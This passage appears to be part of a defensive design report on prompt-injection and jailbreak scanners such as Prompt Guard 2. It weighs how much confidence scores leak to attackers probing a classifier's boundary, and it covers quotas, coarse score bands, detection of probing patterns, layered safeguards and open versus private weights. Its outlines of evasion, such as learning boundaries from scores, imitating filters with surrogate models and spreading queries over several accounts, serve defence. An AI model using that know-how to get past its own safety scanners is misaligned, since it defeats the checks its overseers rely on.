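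Attackers can learn a classifier's boundary more easily from detailed scores than from verdicts alone. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on classifiers by whether the attacker receives confidence scores or only final labels, and calls the label-only setting "more restrictive". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends withholding confidence scores or making them less precise where the application allows.

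It is hard to say how often people probe scanners in this way. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing web page detector that sent uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, the researchers found 100 that somebody had altered to fool the detector, using simple changes such as cropping or blurring an image. Hiding the scores would probably have made little difference to those attackers. But the sample contained only uncertain cases, so anyone who had fooled the detector completely would not appear in it. NIST also mentions researchers who evaded Proofpoint's e-mail filter after training a model to imitate it, although that demonstration led to no known attacks.

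### Who needs which feedback

A blocked user mainly needs to know that their prompt was blocked and how to get the block reviewed. The teacher would do the same thing whether the score was 0.97 or 0.91. A developer needs the score to see whether a wrongly blocked prompt was just above the threshold or far above it. Researchers need the most detail. Shire and Kim had to use every prompt's score to show that no threshold would fix their detectors.

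In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who appears to be on the company's staff explains that its moderation scores are meant to help developers enforce their own policies and decide whether to show generated text to users.

Many chatbots stream their replies, showing the words as the model produces them. According to OpenAI's guide, if an application requests scores along with a streamed reply, they arrive only after the model has finished. An operator who wants to withhold flagged text therefore has to hold back the whole reply until the scores arrive. Otherwise, the application can only remove words that the user may already have read.

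### How much one answer can reveal

The *bit* gives a rough way to compare formats. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a scanner can give N different answers, one answer reveals at most log₂(N) bits.

A vendor can vary how much detail its scores give. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores website visits for signs of fraud, has 11 score levels, but a customer gets only four of them before an automatic security review, according to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*.

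| What the answer contains | Possible answers | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three bands | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A reCAPTCHA score before the review | 4 | 2 bits |
| A reCAPTCHA score at full detail | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| A whole number from 1 to 99, as at Cloudflare | 99 | 6.6 bits |
| A score from 0.0000 to 1.0000 | 10,001 | 13.3 bits |

These figures are upper limits, because real answers are not equally likely. If a scanner flags 1% of ordinary messages, each verdict on them reveals only about 0.08 bits on average, because the user could nearly always have guessed it. In the DeBERTa training run described earlier, few of the harmless stress prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so three bands with those edges would have revealed 1.2 bits on average instead of the maximum of 1.6.

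Many of the bits in a precise score are also unrelated to the boundary. The last two digits of 0.9731, for example, give almost no information about which prompts fall below a threshold of 0.70. A four-decimal score therefore doesn't let somebody learn the boundary 13 times as fast as a verdict does, and the real advantage depends on the guard model.

The ceilings add up when a response has several fields. Thirteen category scores with four decimals each could reveal up to 173 bits, although overlap between the categories would lower that figure. Naming a category can reveal much less. If the only possible answers are "allowed", "blocked as a jailbreak" and "blocked as prompt injection", the ceiling is 1.6 bits, the same as for three bands. The category is probably more useful to the teacher than a band.

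A visible block always reveals something to the user. The teacher expected a lesson plan and got an error message, so they know the verdict however the operator words the message. Milder actions can reveal more than a plain block. If a website follows Cloudflare's example rules and challenges some visitors instead of blocking them, visitors never see a score, but they do see whether they were allowed through, challenged or blocked. The most these three outcomes can reveal is the same as for three score bands.

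An operator could hide the verdict by logging attacks without stopping them, which gives up the protection, or by returning a fake answer, which would deceive the teacher too.

### Sign-in and quotas

If people have to sign in, the operator can link queries to an account and limit how many each account can make. RAND, a US research organisation, includes restricting a model's interface to authorised users in its list of security controls, partly to defend against model theft. A draft requirement from HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, would cap the total number and rate of calls for each user.

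Limits on queries per minute and per day both matter. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a nonprofit foundation's security guide, gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries, which takes about a week at one query a minute. At 50 queries a day, it would take 200 days. Quotas also give the operator more time to notice the attack.

The same limits slow honest testing. A developer who follows 0DIN's advice to test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts would need 40 days at 50 prompts a day. The operator therefore needs a way to grant larger quotas to people it has checked. Requiring sign-in also deters some people who would report a fault, because they won't want to attach their names to a suspicious prompt.

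People can get around a per-user quota by opening several accounts. OWASP suggests making accounts harder to create, for example with identity checks, and capping total use across all users. But a few heavy users could then exhaust the shared cap and lock out everyone else. MITRE warns that quotas may not stop attacks that need few queries or that attackers prepare on their own model. NIST cautions that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" trying to steal a model can get around both query limits and detection of suspicious queries.

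### Showing less detail

Coarse bands reveal less with each answer while still giving users a rough result. They mostly make work harder for developers. If "high" starts at 0.70, harmless prompts scoring 0.71 and 0.97 look the same, and the developer can't tell which one a small change in the threshold would fix. OWASP makes an exception for products whose users need the confidence score to do their work, such as medical decision support, but still recommends giving them the least detail they need.

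OWASP also mentions adding random noise to the score, but this makes faults harder to report because the vendor may get a different number for the same prompt. Neither rounding nor noise gives strong protection alone. OWASP notes that people can still estimate confidence from how verdicts vary, and advises operators to test how much a change reduces the risk.

Hiding the score on the page doesn't help if users can find it elsewhere. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* warns that scores not meant for users can turn up in logs and in the responses that software sends. A web page could display "high" while the data behind it contains 0.9731. Before launch, the operator should inspect what reaches the user's browser, including error messages.

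A *uniform block message* is the same whatever stopped the prompt, so the user can't tell whether it was the scanner, the model's own refusal or a rule about message length. The response code and the delay have to match as well, or they will reveal the cause. The message also gives no hint about what to change, which is a drawback for a teacher whose prompt was blocked by mistake.

A reference number partly makes up for that loss by letting support staff find the record. A participant in *New feature* recommends storing each moderation result with a request number and the user's identity, but without the message itself unless there is a legal reason to keep it. The teacher would then have to send the message again with the complaint, because reviewers would have no copy of it.

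Some categories need their own message. For example, OpenAI's moderation service has a category for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to. These users need to be told where to get help, so a generic error would be a bad response even if it revealed nothing about the scanner.

### A test page separate from the live product

A vendor can offer a public test page that isn't tied to any customer's threshold. The page might show whether a prompt passes a fixed demonstration threshold, while each live product uses its own, so a pass on the page doesn't guarantee a pass in the product.

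Developers can't reproduce a block on a public test page that doesn't use the live configuration. A prompt may pass on the page and fail in the product, and the support team will have to explain why. Developers therefore need a second tool, behind a sign-in, that uses the live configuration.

The separation protects less than it seems to if the same guard model runs behind both. Changing the threshold changes which prompts are flagged, but the model still ranks them in the same order. Exact scores would reveal much of that ranking, so a public page should return only a verdict or a coarse score band. Using a different guard model for the public page would hide more, but visitors wouldn't be trying the actual product.

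### Spotting long runs of similar queries

Probing may leave a pattern that isn't visible in any single prompt. OWASP recommends grouping each user's prompts over a period and looking for dense clusters of nearly identical text. MITRE likewise advises monitoring for query patterns associated with attempts to fool a classifier. The operator can then limit how quickly the account can send prompts, return less detail or ask a person to review the activity.

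Honest work can look like probing. A developer who rewords one message 20 times to see how stable the verdict is produces a dense cluster of similar messages, and so does a user who keeps trying to get past a wrong block. When few users are probing, most of the users a detector flags can be honest. Suppose five of 10,000 users are probing the scanner, and the detector catches four of them but also flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 54 people, 50 of them by mistake. A sensible first response would be to return verdicts without scores to those accounts for a while, because suspending them would punish more than 12 honest users for every prober caught.

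The operator also has to store prompts, or numerical summaries of them, long enough to compare them, which may conflict with its privacy rules. The method works only if the operator can tell which queries come from the same person, and OWASP acknowledges that people can spread their queries over several identities.

### Safeguards behind the scanner

The most reliable way to reduce the harm from probing is to add other safeguards, so that attackers gain less by learning what the scanner misses. MITRE recommends checks at several stages, including on retrieved documents, the model's output and the actions of an AI agent, with human approval for irreversible actions. NIST goes further and suggests designing the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output when malicious people use it.

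If a scanner and a check on the model's output each miss 10% of attacks, and their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If an attacker learns to get past the scanner every time, the output check still stops 90% of their attacks, as long as prompts that get past the scanner don't also tend to get past the output check. NIST warns that detectors can fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor, so a second classifier trained on similar data may add little protection.

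Fixed permissions avoid that weakness. A recipe chatbot with no access to payments can't send money, whatever its scanner and model do. If a product needs that access, a person can approve large payments, but this takes staff time and delays every honest customer who makes one.

Extra classifiers add delays and false alarms, and they may leave gaps. For example, when a developer asks OpenAI for moderation scores along with a reply, the moderation covers what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but not the tool's name or description. Detecting an attack hidden in the description would need a different check.

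### When the guard model is public

Most of these defences depend on people reaching the guard model only through the operator's service. Anyone who has the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on their own computer and see exact scores, with no quota or logging. OWASP says that limits on access, volume and output detail help unless the attacker can use the same model or a similar one.

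Meta released the first Prompt Guard with a model card that says the scanner is "not immune to adaptive attacks" and explains that attackers can work directly against an openly released model. The download page for its successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, asks for a full legal name, date of birth and organisation. The form gives Meta a record of who asked for the model, but it doesn't limit what people do with their copies.

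An operator that uses a public model can still keep its threshold, its other safeguards and any further training private. Further training changes the scores, so a public copy should be a less exact guide to them. It may still be a fairly good one, since NIST notes that separately trained models often learn overlapping boundaries and that attacks on one can work on another. A private threshold protects even less, because it is a single number applied to scores that anyone can compute.

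### Openness or secrecy

The best argument for openness is that outsiders find faults that vendors miss or don't publish. Shire and Kim could measure how often Prompt Guard 2 flags harmless questions about security because they could run it themselves. Liu could trace PIGuard's uneven results to its training data because that data was public. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked strong in weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. A secret scanner may also look strong only because its tests were weak, and nobody outside the company could check.

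Secrecy also burdens people unequally, because a determined attacker can learn a good deal from verdicts alone, while the teacher lacks the time and skill to work out why a scanner blocked a lesson plan. And operators can run a public model on their own machines, so they don't have to send users' prompts to a vendor. Meta's *Prompt Guard* presents the open release of the second version as a way to help developers reduce the risk from attacks.

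One argument for secrecy is that a vendor can publish its model weights later but can't take them back once they are public. If hundreds of products rely on one public model, a way around it may work in many of them. Even a modest obstacle can turn away casual attackers and give the operator time to react to serious ones. NIST and MITRE both list limiting public technical information as a defence. A vendor can still allow outside scrutiny by showing exact scores to auditors and vetted researchers under an agreement.

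Nobody seems to have measured whether outsiders with open access to prompt scanners get faults fixed before attackers exploit them, though much depends on it. Most operators face a narrower choice, because their vendor has already decided whether to publish the weights. If the weights are public, hiding exact scores from developers makes their work harder and protects very little. If the model is private, the vendor can publish error rates, category definitions and a record of changes without revealing much about how the model scores any particular prompt. Access to exact scores can then require a sign-in.

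### Access levels and wording

The table gives a reasonable starting point for a scanner with a private guard model.

| Group | Scan result | Other information | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Blocked or not blocked | How to request a review, published error rates, and sources of help for categories such as self-harm | A small daily quota on the test page |
| Signed-in developers | Category and band, with exact scores for their own application after a security check | Category definitions, scanner version and the threshold they set | A personal quota and a log of queries |
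| Reviewers | The score, after they have recorded their own judgement of the prompt | The written policy and relevant context | Access to their own cases only |
| Auditors | Exact scores for random samples of blocked and allowed prompts | Live thresholds, version history, error rates by language and topic, and access logs | A written agreement, with personal details masked |

Developers who set a live threshold can't do that job with bands alone, so the security check shouldn't take long.

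The wording of a block message should match what the operator knows. "We are 97% certain that you attempted a jailbreak" would usually be false, since a score of 0.97 may mean only a 3% chance of an attack when attacks are rare. That wording also accuses the user of something the scanner didn't measure. A better message would be: "An automated check stopped this message. The check sometimes makes mistakes. You can reword the message or request a review, quoting reference 4821."

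A developer's screen can show the score together with how often reviewers found similar scores to be right: "Jailbreak score 0.97. Reviewers checked 100 prompts from this application with scores of 0.95 or more and judged 31 to be jailbreaks." If nobody has done that check, the screen should show: "Jailbreak score 0.97. We have not measured how often scores like this are right in this application."

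Internal records need the same care, especially if the operator suspends accounts that collect many flags. Operators should record that the scanner flagged the text as a jailbreak, rather than that the user attempted one, because the user could have pasted in a suspicious e-mail to ask whether it was safe. They should also record whether the flagged text came from the user or the model. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so an operator who ignored the difference would count the model's words against the user.
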